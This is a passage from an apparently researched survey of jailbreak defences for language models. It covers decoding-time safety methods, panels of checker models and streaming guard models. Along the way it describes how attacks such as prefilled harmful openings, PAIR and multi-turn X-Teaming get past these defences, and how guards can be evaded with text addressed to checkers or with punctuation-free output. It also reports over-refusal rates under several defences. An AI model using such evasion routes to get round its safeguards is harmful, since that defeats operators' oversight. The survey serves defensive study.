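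Helpfulness on MT-Bench fell slightly, from 6.70 to 6.63 on Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 on Llama-2. But MT-Bench contains few requests that sound harmful. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B the harmless requests in XSTest, false refusals rose from 20.0% to 28.4% as judged by a language model, and from 26.8% to 65.6% as measured by phrase matching. Many replies probably opened with an apology and then answered the question, which would explain the gap between 28.4% and 65.6%.

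SafeDecoding did less well on newer models in tests by Shen and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own method. On Qwen3-8B, PAIR's success rate fell from 26% to 16%, but AutoDAN's rose from 6% to 14%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 93.2% to 82.3%.

### After the second token

A model can refuse in its first words and still give harmful help later. Xu and colleagues found this in 31 of 250 replies. SafeDecoding cannot correct it because its expert model has stopped running by then.

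An attacker who can write the start of the reply bypasses the defence almost completely. Wang and colleagues started the model's reply with the first ten tokens of a harmful answer. On Llama-2-7B, the attack succeeded 33.0% of the time without a defence and 33.9% with SafeDecoding; on Vicuna, the rates were 68.2% and 64.6%. SafeDecoding still controls the first two tokens that the model writes, but these come partway through a harmful answer. Its expert learned only from complete refusals, so it probably has little tendency to break off there.

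Extending the protection by a few tokens might not be enough. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked models' internal activations during successful jailbreaks. In Vicuna 7B, the activations moved almost at once towards those typical of harmful requests, but in Llama-2-7B this took more than 37 tokens.

### Speculative decoding

Running an expert for the whole reply normally doubles the computation, but a small expert can recover some of the time through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. In the standard version, the software divides the large model's probability for a drafted token by the draft model's and accepts the token with that probability, or always if the ratio is above 1. After a rejection, it draws the replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the large model did. These rules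 give exactly the same distribution of replies as the large model alone.

Some systems loosen the acceptance rule to gain speed, which can weaken safety. In *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six such systems, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to draft for an 8-billion-parameter one. On average, the pair kept 92% of the large model's advantage over the small one in school mathematics, but only 68% of its advantage in resisting jailbreaks. Most of the damage came from the first few tokens. Checking those more strictly reduced attack success by up to 92% and kept nearly all the speed.

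### A small expert that also drafts

Speculative safety-aware decoding (SSD), Wang and colleagues' method, uses one small model as both the expert and the draft model. In the main tests, this was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and the target models had 7 or 13 billion. Wang and colleagues used a method from Qi and colleagues to train TinyLlama to recover from a harmful opening, so it can start refusing partway through a reply.

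A small expert also makes poorer word choices. With SafeDecoding's rule and a fixed α, the combined model either lost much of its ability in mathematics or remained easy to attack. SSD therefore adjusts the rule to how well the two models agree:

1. The expert drafts three tokens, and the target model computes its own probabilities for them in one pass.
2. The software combines the two models' probabilities with SafeDecoding's formula and keeps the draft up to the first token that the combined model rejects.
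3. After every seven tokens of the reply, it calculates the match ratio, the share of those tokens that the expert drafted and the combined model accepted. The threshold starts at 0.6, so five matches out of seven count as agreement and four as disagreement.

While the models agree, the software chooses from their shared candidates with α = 0.3 on Llama-2. If the target model's favourite tokens are missing from the shared list, it uses the target model's own top ten instead. When the models disagree, the candidates are the top ten from either model and α rises to 0.8. A refusal word can then win even if the target model ranks it far down, which SafeDecoding's shared list might prevent. (The algorithm in the paper's appendix has these two cases the wrong way round, presumably by mistake.)

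Both values are below 1, so on Llama-2 the expert can change a token's probability but can't rule the token out. On Vicuna, Wang and colleagues raised α to 2 when the two models disagreed, which lets the expert rule out any token it considers less than half as likely as the target model does.

With ten tokens of a harmful answer already in place, SSD reduced attack success from 33.0% to 3.6% on Llama-2-7B and from 68.2% to 10.9% on Vicuna. Shen and colleagues found a smaller reduction on Vicuna, from 66.7% to 26.4%. False refusals on XSTest barely rose on Llama-2-7B, from 20.0% to 20.8%. The main loss was in mathematics, where Llama-2-13B's score on GSM8K fell from 32.3% to 26.5%.

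SSD took 0.92 times as long per token as ordinary decoding on Vicuna, 0.89 times on Llama-2-7B and 0.71 times on Llama-2-13B, where it was about 1.4 times as fast. But it would probably be a slowdown for the many operators who already use speculative decoding, which by itself made 8-billion-parameter models about 1.8 times as fast on mathematics in tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Shen and colleagues measured 17.0 tokens per second with SSD and 17.8 with their own method, which runs both models for every token and drafts nothing. SSD spent much of its time building the candidate lists, so better software might speed it up.

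### Judging every candidate

Root Defense Strategies (RDS) also covers the whole reply, but it replaces the expert with a small classifier that reads the target model's internal activations. Zeng and colleagues trained the classifier on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. At every step, RDS takes the target model's most probable tokens, computes the activations that would follow each one, and uses the classifier's scores to choose among them.

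The paper's formula picks the candidate with the highest harm score, although the text describes this as preferring less harmful tokens. The highest score favors refusal because, when the request is harmful, refusing leaves the activations closer to the classifier's harmful side than complying does. This may be because a model that is refusing still treats the request as harmful.

Running the full model on every candidate slowed Vicuna 7B's output from 41.7 to 21.3 tokens per second. Zeng and colleagues therefore borrowed a component from EAGLE, a speculative decoding method. The component has one fully connected layer and one transformer layer, and it predicts the next activations from the current ones and a candidate token. With it, output rose to 73.2 tokens per second.

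Part of that gain may come from bypassing the large model. The paper doesn't describe a step where the full model checks the chosen tokens, so the guarantee of ordinary speculative decoding doesn't apply. Helpfulness fell only slightly, from 4.49 to 4.38 out of 5 on Vicuna 13B and from 4.63 to 4.42 on Llama-2.

Vicuna 7B complied with 89% of the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI collection without a defence, 21% with SafeDecoding and 16% with RDS. It refused 4% of harmless requests from XSTest without a defence, 64% with SafeDecoding and 0% with RDS. The harmful requests were direct, so these tests don't show how RDS handles jailbreaks. RDS also can't produce a refusal if none of the target model's most probable tokens leads to one.

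### Adding a rewind to the draft check

Drafting also makes it convenient to rewind, because the software already discards rejected drafts. In *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the small model drafts a whole step of the reply, and the target model processes that step to rate its quality. A small network uses the activations from the same pass to rate the step's safety, so the safety rating adds hardly any computation.

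If the step seems unsafe, the software discards it, inserts a reminder to check for harm, has the small model write several alternatives, and keeps the one with the highest safety score. Xu, Zhang and colleagues report that with Qwen3-32B as the target model, attack success fell by 15% and harmless tasks ran 2.06 times as fast as without speculative decoding. They trained the safety network on labels from the guard model Qwen3Guard, so it may repeat that model's mistakes.

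### What the operator needs

| Method | Access to the target model | Extra components | Part of the reply covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | Token probabilities | Safety-trained copy | First two tokens |
| SSD | Token probabilities | Small safety-trained model | All |
| RDS | Token probabilities and activations | Classifier and drafting component | All |
| SafeSpec | Token probabilities and activations | Draft model and safety network | All |

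All four methods need control of the decoding loop, so a customer who receives only finished text from another company's model can't add them. SafeDecoding and SSD also need two models with the same vocabulary, because the formula combines their probabilities for the same token. A copy of the target model always has the same vocabulary, but SSD needs a much smaller model that shares it, and not every model family includes one.

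## Panels of checkers that can reject a finished reply

A customer who can't control a model's decoding can still have other models check each finished reply before showing it to anyone. Watts and Sokol (2024), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, propose a panel of n checkers. A generator drafts a complete reply, and each checker votes to approve or reject it. If k or more reject the draft, the software discards it and the generator writes another from the same prompt, until a draft passes.

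The checkers are copies of one language model with identical instructions, but they can disagree because the software draws each checker's words at random. No checker sees another's reasoning, which Watts and Sokol intended to guard against groupthink.

### The password experiment

Watts and Sokol tested the scheme on a customer-service bot for an invented company. The bot ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was several generations old by 2026. Its instructions included an employee password and an order never to reveal any part of it. One attack prompt made the bot leak information about the password in 20 of 100 trials.

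Each checker, also a GPT-3.5 model, read the attack and the bot's reply, reasoned in writing, and ended with "Acceptable" or "Unacceptable". A second GPT-3.5 call turned that text into a yes or no. The two calls for each check together cost 41% more than writing the reply.

Detecting a leaked password is easier than judging whether a text is harmful, because the checkers knew the password and only had to notice whether the reply gave any of it away. Watts and Sokol also used a single attack prompt, which they had not designed to mislead the checkers.

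### Leakage and the number of attempts

Three quantities determine how well such a panel works. Let q be the share of drafts that are bad, β the chance that a bad draft passes the panel, and g the chance that a good one passes. On each attempt, the user gets a bad reply with probability qβ and a good reply with probability (1 − q)g. Otherwise the software tries again under the same conditions. The share of delivered replies that are bad is therefore

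leakage = qβ / (qβ + (1 − q)g)

An event with probability s on each independent attempt takes 1/s attempts on average, so

expected attempts = 1 / (qβ + (1 − q)g)

If q is 0.2, as in the password experiment, and each of three checkers rejects 80% of bad drafts and 10% of good ones, the results depend on how many rejections discard a draft. When one is enough (k = 1) and the checkers err independently, a bad draft passes with probability 0.2³ = 0.008 and a good one with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Leakage is 0.0016/0.5848, or 0.27%, and the generator needs 1.71 attempts on average. With one call to write each draft and three to check it, a delivered reply takes about 6.8 model calls. If each check takes two calls, as in the experiment, it takes about 12.

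Now suppose the three checkers always agree. They then work exactly like one checker, and leakage is 5.3%, nearly twenty times as high.

| Panel | β | g | Leakage | Attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 1 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| One checker | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.3% | 1.32 | 2.6 |
| Three that always agree | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.3% | 1.32 | 5.3 |
| Three independent, two rejections needed | 0.104 | 0.972 | 2.6% | 1.25 | 5.0 |
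| Three independent, one rejection enough | 0.008 | 0.729 | 0.27% | 1.71 | 6.8 |

Real checkers probably fall between these extremes. If half of each checker's misses are bad drafts that every checker misses, and the other half are independent, three checkers reduce leakage only to 3.4%. With ten checkers and k = 1, leakage rises to 6.7%, because the panel still passes the bad drafts that every checker misses while wrongly rejecting about two thirds of the good ones. Raising k would let more good drafts through, but no choice of n and k could bring leakage below 2.4%, because the shared misses would still pass.

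### Two ways to estimate the failure rate

To choose n and k, an operator needs estimates of these quantities. Watts and Sokol had the bot write 50 replies to the attack, 11 of which leaked, and had each reply checked 50 times. The checkers approved leaking replies 18.4% of the time and good replies 95.3% of the time.

Their first estimator assumes that every leaking reply has the same 18.4% chance of approval. For three checkers and k = 1, it predicts leakage of 0.2% at 7.7 times the cost of an unchecked reply. (The printed formulas have two slips. They use approval rates where they need disapproval rates, and they divide the cost by the chance of rejection instead of the chance of acceptance. With both corrected, they give the published figures.)

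The second estimator uses a separate approval rate for each of the 50 replies, calculates each reply's chance of passing the panel, and averages the results. Some leaks are harder to notice than others, so checkers tend to miss the same drafts, even though separate random draws make them independent on any one draft. Suppose checkers never approve half of the bad drafts and approve the other half 40% of the time. The average approval rate is still 20%, but three checkers now pass 0.5 × 0.4³ = 3.2% of bad drafts instead of 0.8%. In the earlier example, leakage would rise from 0.27% to 1.1%.

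The two estimators differ greatly at low failure rates. Each tenfold reduction in leaks takes additional compute equal to 3.5 unchecked replies according to the first, and 13.4 according to the second. Watts and Sokol extend both trends to one failure in a trillion, which would take 41 and about 160 times the compute of an unchecked reply.

Fifty replies are too few to support that extrapolation. If one draft in a thousand leaked the password in a way that no checker recognised, the sample would probably not include such a draft, and no panel, however large, could reduce leakage below about 0.1%. The log-linear trend describes only the kinds of leak that appeared in the sample.

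### What happened in the trial

Watts and Sokol then ran the whole system with six checkers and k = 4 until it had delivered 1,000 replies. They knew that other settings were safer and used less compute, but chose this one to get enough failures to count. The generator wrote 1,137 drafts, and the panel rejected 137, only one of them wrongly. Of the 1,000 delivered replies, 32 (3.2%) leaked, which is between the first estimator's prediction of 2.2% and the second's of 4.2%.

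The panel passed 32 of 168 leaking drafts, a miss rate of 19%, whereas six checkers approving independently at a rate of 18.4% each would have passed only 8%. Leaking drafts happened to be rarer than in the sample of 50, at 15% instead of 22%, which lowered the final figure. The result therefore fell between the two predictions partly by luck.

The trial cost about 10.8 times as much per delivered reply as running the bot alone, based on the measured price of a check. The cheaper setting, with three checkers and k = 1, should do better on both counts, but Watts and Sokol did not test it.

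Retrying until a draft passes becomes dangerous when an attack nearly always works. With q = 0.99 and the three independent checkers from the example, the generator would need 66 attempts on average, and 52% of the delivered replies would be bad. Good drafts are so rare that the bad drafts the panel misses outnumber the good ones it accepts. If the software sent a refusal after the first rejection instead, only 0.8% of requests would get a bad reply. Retrying suits an attack that works one time in five, but an operator who expects stronger attacks needs to limit the number of attempts.

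### AutoDefense: agents with separate roles

AutoDefense doesn't retry. If its panel rejects a reply, the user gets a fixed refusal. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDefense*, also organise the panel differently. Its members, which they call agents, don't vote but work in sequence:

1. The intention analyser reads the reply and describes what it seems meant to do.
2. The prompt analyser guesses which requests could have produced the reply.
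3. The judge reads both analyses and declares the reply valid or invalid.

A coordinator passes messages between the agents. In the two-agent version, one agent does both analyses and another judges, while the one-agent version puts all three steps in a single prompt.

The agents see only the reply and a content policy, not the user's prompt, because a jailbreak in the prompt might mislead them as well. The second step is meant to recover the request without the jailbreak wording, so that a safety-trained model recognises it as something it should refuse. Hiding the prompt offers no protection if an attacker gets the target model to include text addressed to the agents in its reply.

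Because the agents build on one another's work, an error by the first can mislead the rest. The design gives up the independence that Watts and Sokol wanted in exchange for smaller tasks that a weak model can do more reliably.

### Results by number of agents

Zeng and colleagues took 390 harmful questions and added instructions that forbade the model to apologise or to use words such as "cannot". They collected five replies to each question from GPT-3.5. Without a defence, 55.74% of the attempts succeeded. When three agents running on LLaMA-2 13B checked the replies, the rate fell to 7.95%. They also measured false refusals on 1,000 ordinary requests with safe answers.

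| Model used for the agents | Attack success with 1, 2 and 3 agents | False refusals with 1, 2 and 3 agents |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 10.9%, 3.5%, 3.1% | 17.2%, 40.3%, 37.3% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 9.4%, 8.8%, 8.0% | 9.2%, 6.6%, 6.8% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 11.7%, 10.9%, 6.1% | 3.0%, 5.3%, 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4%, 12.9%, 14.0% | 4.4%, 1.0%, 1.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.3%, 22.0%, 22.8% | 4.0%, 0.4%, 0.6% |
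| Vicuna 33B | 28.3%, 28.7%, 23.6% | 2.4%, 0.7%, 1.6% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that more agents usually defend better, but their figures only partly support this. Going from one agent to three raised attack success with five of the nine models they tried. Attack success and the share of harmless replies wrongly rejected both fell with only two models, LLaMA-2 13B and Vicuna 33B. With the others, the extra agents mostly lowered one error rate while raising the other, as a stricter or looser threshold would.

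Even with LLaMA-2 13B, the model in the headline result, a single agent reduced attack success from 55.7% to 9.4%, and adding two more agents lowered it by another 1.5 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking for an analysis before the verdict, which one agent can do.

Adding a different kind of judge helped more. With LLaMA-2 7B, the three-agent system refused 37.3% of ordinary requests. Zeng and colleagues added the guard model Llama Guard as a fourth agent, which rated the reply together with each of the guessed prompts. False refusals fell to 6.8%, while attack success rose to 11.1%. A single agent had about the same attack success but well over twice as many false refusals. Llama Guard probably made different mistakes from the general-purpose model because it is a guard model.

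Running LLaMA-2 13B on an Nvidia H100 chip, the defence took 2.81 seconds per reply with one agent, 5.53 with two and 6.95 with three. Zeng and colleagues argue that the work is the same however it is divided, and that the single agent was faster because it tended to skip steps. With three agents, a reply that takes 20 seconds to write would therefore appear after about 27 seconds.

### A single question about the finished reply

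Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) had already tried a much simpler check in *LLM Self Defense*, with no roles or written analysis. The software puts the finished reply into a new prompt, and a language model judges, yes or no, whether the reply contains harmful content. The judge can be a second instance of the target model or a different model.

Phute and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B with 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies from each. When asked after the text whether it was harmful, both models caught 98% of their own harmful replies, and GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms. Llama 2 wrongly flagged 9% of its own harmless replies and 38% of GPT-3.5's. When the question came before the text, those figures rose to 42% and 80%. One of the replies it flagged explained how to open a spreadsheet. The researchers suggest that asking a model to look for harm before it reads the text makes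 it too cautious.

Their claim that the check reduces attack success to "virtually 0" is based on an easy sample. For Llama 2, they selected explicitly harmful replies, and they could not get the optimised-suffix attack to work at all. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) makes a similar criticism. It reports that self-evaluation remained accurate on text with adversarial suffixes, where Llama Guard failed, but that the check itself can also be attacked.

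In the AutoDefense tests, Self Defense lowered the attack success rate only from 55.7% to 43.6%. A single AutoDefense agent, which makes the same kind of judgement in one pass, lowered it to 9.4%. The instructions therefore appear to matter a great deal, although Zeng and colleagues had little reason to tune the Self Defense prompt, since it was a competing method.

### Tests on newer models

Most of these results describe models that developers have since replaced. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) tested both methods on newer open models and introduced another defence, a small classifier that takes the target model's activations as input. The harmful prompts included requests for malicious code, instructions to ignore earlier instructions (prompt injection), and PAIR jailbreaks. The harmless prompts came from four sets of common-sense and school science questions.

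| Target model | Defence | Malicious code | Prompt injection | PAIR | False refusals, range over four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 9% | 43% | 14% | 0–5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self Defense | 8% | 28% | 8% | 34–55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AutoDefense | 5% | 0% | 16% | 1–7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | None | 24% | 50% | 36% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Self Defense | 18% | 5% | 33% | 2–58% |
| Gemma-3-12B | AutoDefense | 7% | 5% | 19% | 0–7% |

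Self Defense made Llama-3.1-8B refuse between a third and a half of everyday questions, so the false alarms that Phute and colleagues saw in Llama 2 persisted in a newer model. AutoDefense avoided most of these false alarms and stopped more attacks overall, although it had no effect on PAIR attacks against Llama. None of the harmless questions sounded suspicious, so AutoDefense's low false-alarm rates may not hold for requests on sensitive subjects.

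AutoDefense was much slower than Self Defense in tests by Goren and colleagues. With Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDefense took 837 seconds to process 100 PAIR jailbreak prompts, while Self Defense took 253. On one set of science questions, AutoDefense took 292 seconds and Self Defense took 104.

Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison of one, two and three agents. They used GPT-3.5 both as the agents and to generate the replies being checked, which responded to the original attack and two other jailbreak templates. More agents missed fewer harmful replies but raised more false alarms, by amounts that depended on the attack. Zeng and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-3.5, where extra agents missed more harmful replies and refused less. The two tests counted false alarms on different kinds of text, but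 together they suggest that the number of agents alone has no consistent effect.

In their test, Wit and Pang treated a single verdict from a stronger model as the correct answer. An operator could use that model as the only checker, but they say a model such as GPT-4.1 costs up to ten times as much to run as GPT-3.5. The case for a panel of weak checkers would no longer hold if prices changed so that one strong checker cost less than the whole panel.

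### SelfDefend: checking while the target model writes

A panel that reads finished replies can't start until the reply is complete. *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this wait by having the checker read the user's prompt while the target model answers it. The software holds back the answer until the checker responds. If the checker writes "No", meaning it found no problem, the software releases the answer. Otherwise the user gets a refusal that names the harmful part of the request.

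The checker gets one of two instructions. The direct version is to quote any part of the prompt that violates safety rules. The intent version is to summarise what the user really wants and then judge that summary. The direct version's performance depends heavily on the model. With it, GPT-3.5 missed 96% of AutoDAN prompts, while GPT-4 missed 1%.

Because GPT-4 was expensive, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B as a dedicated checker on GPT-4's answers to 38,961 prompts. With GPT-3.5 as the target model, the trained intent version reduced AutoDAN's success from 90% to 8%, PAIR's from 72% to 12% and DrAttack's from 78% to 16%. It hardly affected 805 ordinary requests.

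With Llama-2-7B as the target, the trained checkers added at most about 0.01 seconds on ordinary requests and 0.39 seconds under attack. These figures cover the whole response, so they can be near zero even when the first words appear late. With the intent version, the user may see no text until the checker has written its summary.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also ran the two trained checkers together and refused a request if either objected, which is a panel with n = 2 and k = 1. Against DrAttack on GPT-3.5, the direct checker missed 78% of the prompts and the intent checker missed 18%. The pair also missed 18%, because the direct checker caught nothing that the intent checker missed. The pair refuses slightly more ordinary requests, so they recommend it only where a single checker is too inaccurate.

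SelfDefend can't catch a harmful reply to a prompt that looks harmless. In 2025, Wang, Ji and colleagues, several of whom helped create SelfDefend, compared guards on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SelfDefend lowered average attack success from 23.7% to 16.0% with its direct version and 15.0% with its intent version. Against LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates handwritten jailbreaks, the two versions lowered attack success from 49% to 9% and 3%. Neither version helped against X-Teaming, in which several cooperating models spread an attack over a conversation. That attack succeeded 91% of the time without a defence, 97% with the direct version and 94% with the intent version. Three guards that judged finished replies in the context of the conversation did no better, with attack success of 95% or 96%.

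## Guard models that read the reply as it streams

If a guard model checks only the finished reply, the operator must either hide the text until then or show it unchecked. The operator can instead run the same guard on the unfinished reply, as CARE does every 20 tokens. But developers usually train guard models on complete replies, and such models often misjudge fragments.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on complete replies and then ran them after every token. Their largest classifier, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, wrongly flagged 7% of harmless replies when it judged finished text and 37% when it judged each unfinished version. It still caught 98% of the harmful replies, so the loss in accuracy came from false alarms.

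Guards from other developers have the same problem. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested WildGuard on replies that included the model's reasoning. WildGuard scored an F1 of 95.4 out of 100 when it judged complete replies. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful replies that the guard flags. When WildGuard judged the same kind of reply a few words at a time, it stopped 45% of the harmless ones.

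### The invocation schedule

Yu and colleagues describe a streaming guard by its invocation schedule, the list of points at which the software calls it. For a reply of T tokens, the schedule is

Γ = (γ₁, γ₂, …, γ_K), with 1 ≤ γ₁ < γ₂ < … < γ_K ≤ T

where each γ is the number of tokens written when a call takes place. The software must be able to choose each point from the text so far, without knowing what comes next.

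The schedule of guard calls can range from (1, 2, …, T), a call after every token, to (T), a single call at the end. CARE's schedule with a 40-token buffer is (20, 40, 60, …). Calling the guard after every token allows the earliest stop, but many of the calls come mid-phrase, and each call is another chance for a false alarm.

A guard can check a reply after every token without rereading it, by keeping its own key-value cache and processing only the newest token. It passes the result to a classification head, a small added layer that outputs a label or a score. The first three designs below work this way and differ mainly in what their developers trained the head to predict.

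### Streaming Content Monitor: a label for every word

Li, Sheng and colleagues trained their Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) with a label on every token. To get these labels, they built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts with replies. A language model marked each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, the researchers labelled nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and words such as prepositions as harmless.

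This rule is crude because, in a harmful sentence about poaching, it would give "river" the same label as "trap". Li, Sheng and colleagues had first tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, and comparing the probabilities from an uncensored and a safety-trained version of the same model, but neither method gave reasonable labels.

During training, SCM has a second scorer that judges the whole reply from its last token. The training minimises

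L = α·L_tok + (1 − α)·L_hol + β·L_logic

L_tok penalises wrong token scores and L_hol penalises a wrong score for the whole reply, while α and β set the weights. The last term links the two scorers:

L_logic = −log(1 − c + c·m)

Here c is the probability that the reply is harmful and m is the highest score of any token in it. If c is 0.9 but m is only 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. Raising m to 0.9 lowers the penalty to 0.09, so the monitor learns to find at least one harmful token in every harmful reply. The term barely penalizes high token scores in a reply that is probably harmless. If c is 0.05 and m is 0.9, the penalty is only 0.005, so discouraging false alarms in harmless text depends on the token labels.

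In use, SCM runs without the second scorer and stops the reply once it has flagged k tokens in total. A higher k means fewer false alarms but more missed harm. Over the range of k that Li, Sheng and colleagues tested, precision rose from about 84% to 98% while recall fell from about 99% to 91%. They chose the best k between 1 and 10 for each model.

With these settings, the three sizes of SCM had a macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless replies, between 95.6 and 97.9. On average, the monitor stopped a harmful reply after processing 18% of it. It stopped about half of the harmful replies within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%.

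Li, Sheng and colleagues measured how promptly the monitor responded by position in the reply, not in seconds. The delay in seconds should be small, because the monitor runs alongside the target model. By the calculation used earlier for the 8-billion-parameter model, fetching the weights takes about 7 milliseconds per token for the largest SCM and about 0.5 milliseconds for the smallest, which has half a billion parameters.

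The accuracy figures may not carry over to other text, because the test replies come from the same collection as the training replies. The counts for the original collection also suggest that an uncensored Llama model wrote about 40% of the harmful replies and none of the harmless ones, so a classifier could partly learn to recognise that model's style.

### Qwen3Guard-Stream: finding where the harm begins

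*Qwen3Guard*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has two versions. One writes out a verdict on complete text, and the other uses a classification head to check text as it streams. Each comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), both sort text into three levels: safe, unsafe, and "controversial", for content that some operators would allow and others would not. Controversial text counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

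The streaming version learns to detect the point where a reply becomes unsafe. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes its training labels, which mark every token before the first unsafe one as safe, and that token and all later ones as unsafe or controversial. Unlike SCM's labels, these don't change back to safe when a harmful passage ends. They take a lot of work to produce, because finding the exact boundary requires sampled continuations and a judge.

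Qwen3Guard-Stream stops a reply after two unsafe predictions in a row. This handles long replies better than SCM's running total. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless tokens, independently of one another:

| Rule for stopping | Harmless 400-token replies stopped | Harmless 1,000-token replies stopped |
|---|---|---|
| First flagged token | 98% | Nearly all |
| Ten flagged tokens in total | 0.8% | 54% |
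| Two flagged tokens in a row | 4% | 9% |

A running total never goes down, so a long harmless reply eventually reaches the threshold. A guard that misclassifies one token will often misclassify the next, so the rule requiring two flagged tokens in a row is weaker than it appears in the table.

The streaming version of the guard is somewhat less accurate than the version for complete text. On six collections of replies, the 8-billion-parameter version for complete text averages an F1 of 83.6 in strict mode, and the streaming version averages 80.4. The 4-billion-parameter streaming model scores slightly higher than the 8-billion-parameter streaming model, at 81.0.

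Kavumba and colleagues tested how promptly the guard reacts, using 813 unsafe replies from Qwen's own test set. In strict mode, the 8-billion-parameter model flagged 89.9% of the replies by the end of the first unsafe sentence, flagged 2.2% later, and missed 7.9%. In 91% of these replies, the harm was in the first sentence, so the test gives little evidence about harm that develops gradually. The test also counts a stop as on time even if the user has already read nearly all of the unsafe sentence.

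### StreamGuard: forecasting the rest of the reply

Kavumba and colleagues at SB Intuitions designed StreamGuard to estimate how harmful the rest of a reply is likely to be. Their example is a reply that opens "To build a bomb, first you must". A guard that looks for the boundary where a reply becomes harmful may call this opening safe, because it contains no instructions yet. But most ways of finishing the sentence would be harmful, so a guard that forecasts the rest can stop the reply there, before the model has written any usable detail.

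To obtain the forecasts for training, the researchers cut a reply at some token and have language models write the rest, in what they call rollouts. Four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families each write four continuations, and a Qwen3Guard model scores the 16 completed replies for harm. The target for that point is the average score:

v = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₆) / 16

If the judge scores 12 continuations as 1 and 4 as 0, the target is 0.75. The guard learns to predict this number from the request and the unfinished reply alone. Its training loss is binary cross-entropy, −[v·log V + (1 − v)·log(1 − V)], where v is the target and V is the guard's prediction. The loss is lowest when V equals v. At the last token the reply is complete, so the target is the label of the finished reply.

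Using rollouts also avoids a problem with giving every fragment the label of its finished reply. Under that simpler scheme, a harmful reply that begins with "The" would train the guard to treat "The" as unsafe. With rollouts, "The" gets a low target unless the request makes harmful continuations likely.

The same example shows why a guard that acts on a forecast stops some harmless replies. The 4 harmless continuations might explain that building a bomb is a crime, or describe how police recognise one. They share their opening with the 12 harmful ones, so the guard has to treat all 16 alike. If it stops every reply with a forecast of at least 0.5, it stops all 16, and is wrong about one in four even though the forecast of 0.75 is accurate. A guard that waited another ten tokens could tell the harmless replies from the harmful ones, but the user might by then have read part of the instructions.

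Kavumba and colleagues measured this trade-off by changing how they combined the 16 scores. Taking the highest score marks the opening as dangerous if any one continuation is harmful, while taking the lowest does so only if all 16 are.

| Training target | Stopped by the end of the unsafe sentence | Missed | Harmless replies stopped (XSTest) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 79.0 |
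| Average score | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% | 80.9 |

The average-score row is for the standard 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard model, which also stops after two consecutive unsafe predictions. It averages an F1 of 81.9 over six collections, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B-strict on the same six. Kavumba and colleagues tested their own model and took the Qwen3Guard scores from that model's published results.

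The 1.5-point difference is weak evidence that forecasting works better in general. About half of it comes from one collection, SafeRLHF, and Qwen3Guard-Stream did better on another, HarmBench. StreamGuard had also trained on other examples from three of the six collections. The gap between StreamGuard and the better 4-billion-parameter Qwen model is only 0.9 points. The timing results are more favourable, because StreamGuard missed 4.9% of the 813 unsafe replies, compared with 7.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, with about the same rate of false alarms on XSTest. But StreamGuard learned from a Qwen3Guard judge, so its forecasts may repeat that judge's mistakes.

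Forecasts are easier than boundary labels to reuse across model families. A boundary label refers to a particular token, and families split text into tokens differently, whereas a forecast applies to a piece of text however it is split. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, trained on reused forecasts, reached an average F1 of 81.3 and missed 3.5% of the unsafe replies.

The rollouts take a lot of compute, but they don't have to cover every token. Labelling every token of a 400-token reply would take 6,400 continuations. Labelling the first token and then every eighth would take about 800, and in the tests this gave the same average F1 as labelling every token, 81.9.

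None of the rollouts happen while a user is waiting. The guards that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The slowest took 97% of the time an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed to write a token, and about 10% of the time a 70-billion-parameter one needed. The guard's decision therefore usually arrives before the next token, if the guard runs on its own hardware.

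### SentGuard: checking one sentence while the model writes the next

SentGuard, a method by Yu and colleagues, runs the guard each time the target model finishes a sentence. The guard judges the reply up to that point while the target model writes the next sentence. The software holds the newest text in a buffer and shows the user each sentence only after it has passed.

The software also splits the text at commas, so the "sentences" are short, averaging 10 tokens in the timing test. An attacker may be able to control the punctuation that sets the schedule. If a prompt makes the model write without punctuation, the first boundary is the end of the reply, and the guard is called only once, at T. The buffer still keeps unchecked text from reaching the user, but the user waits for the whole reply, and the guard can't stop the writing early.

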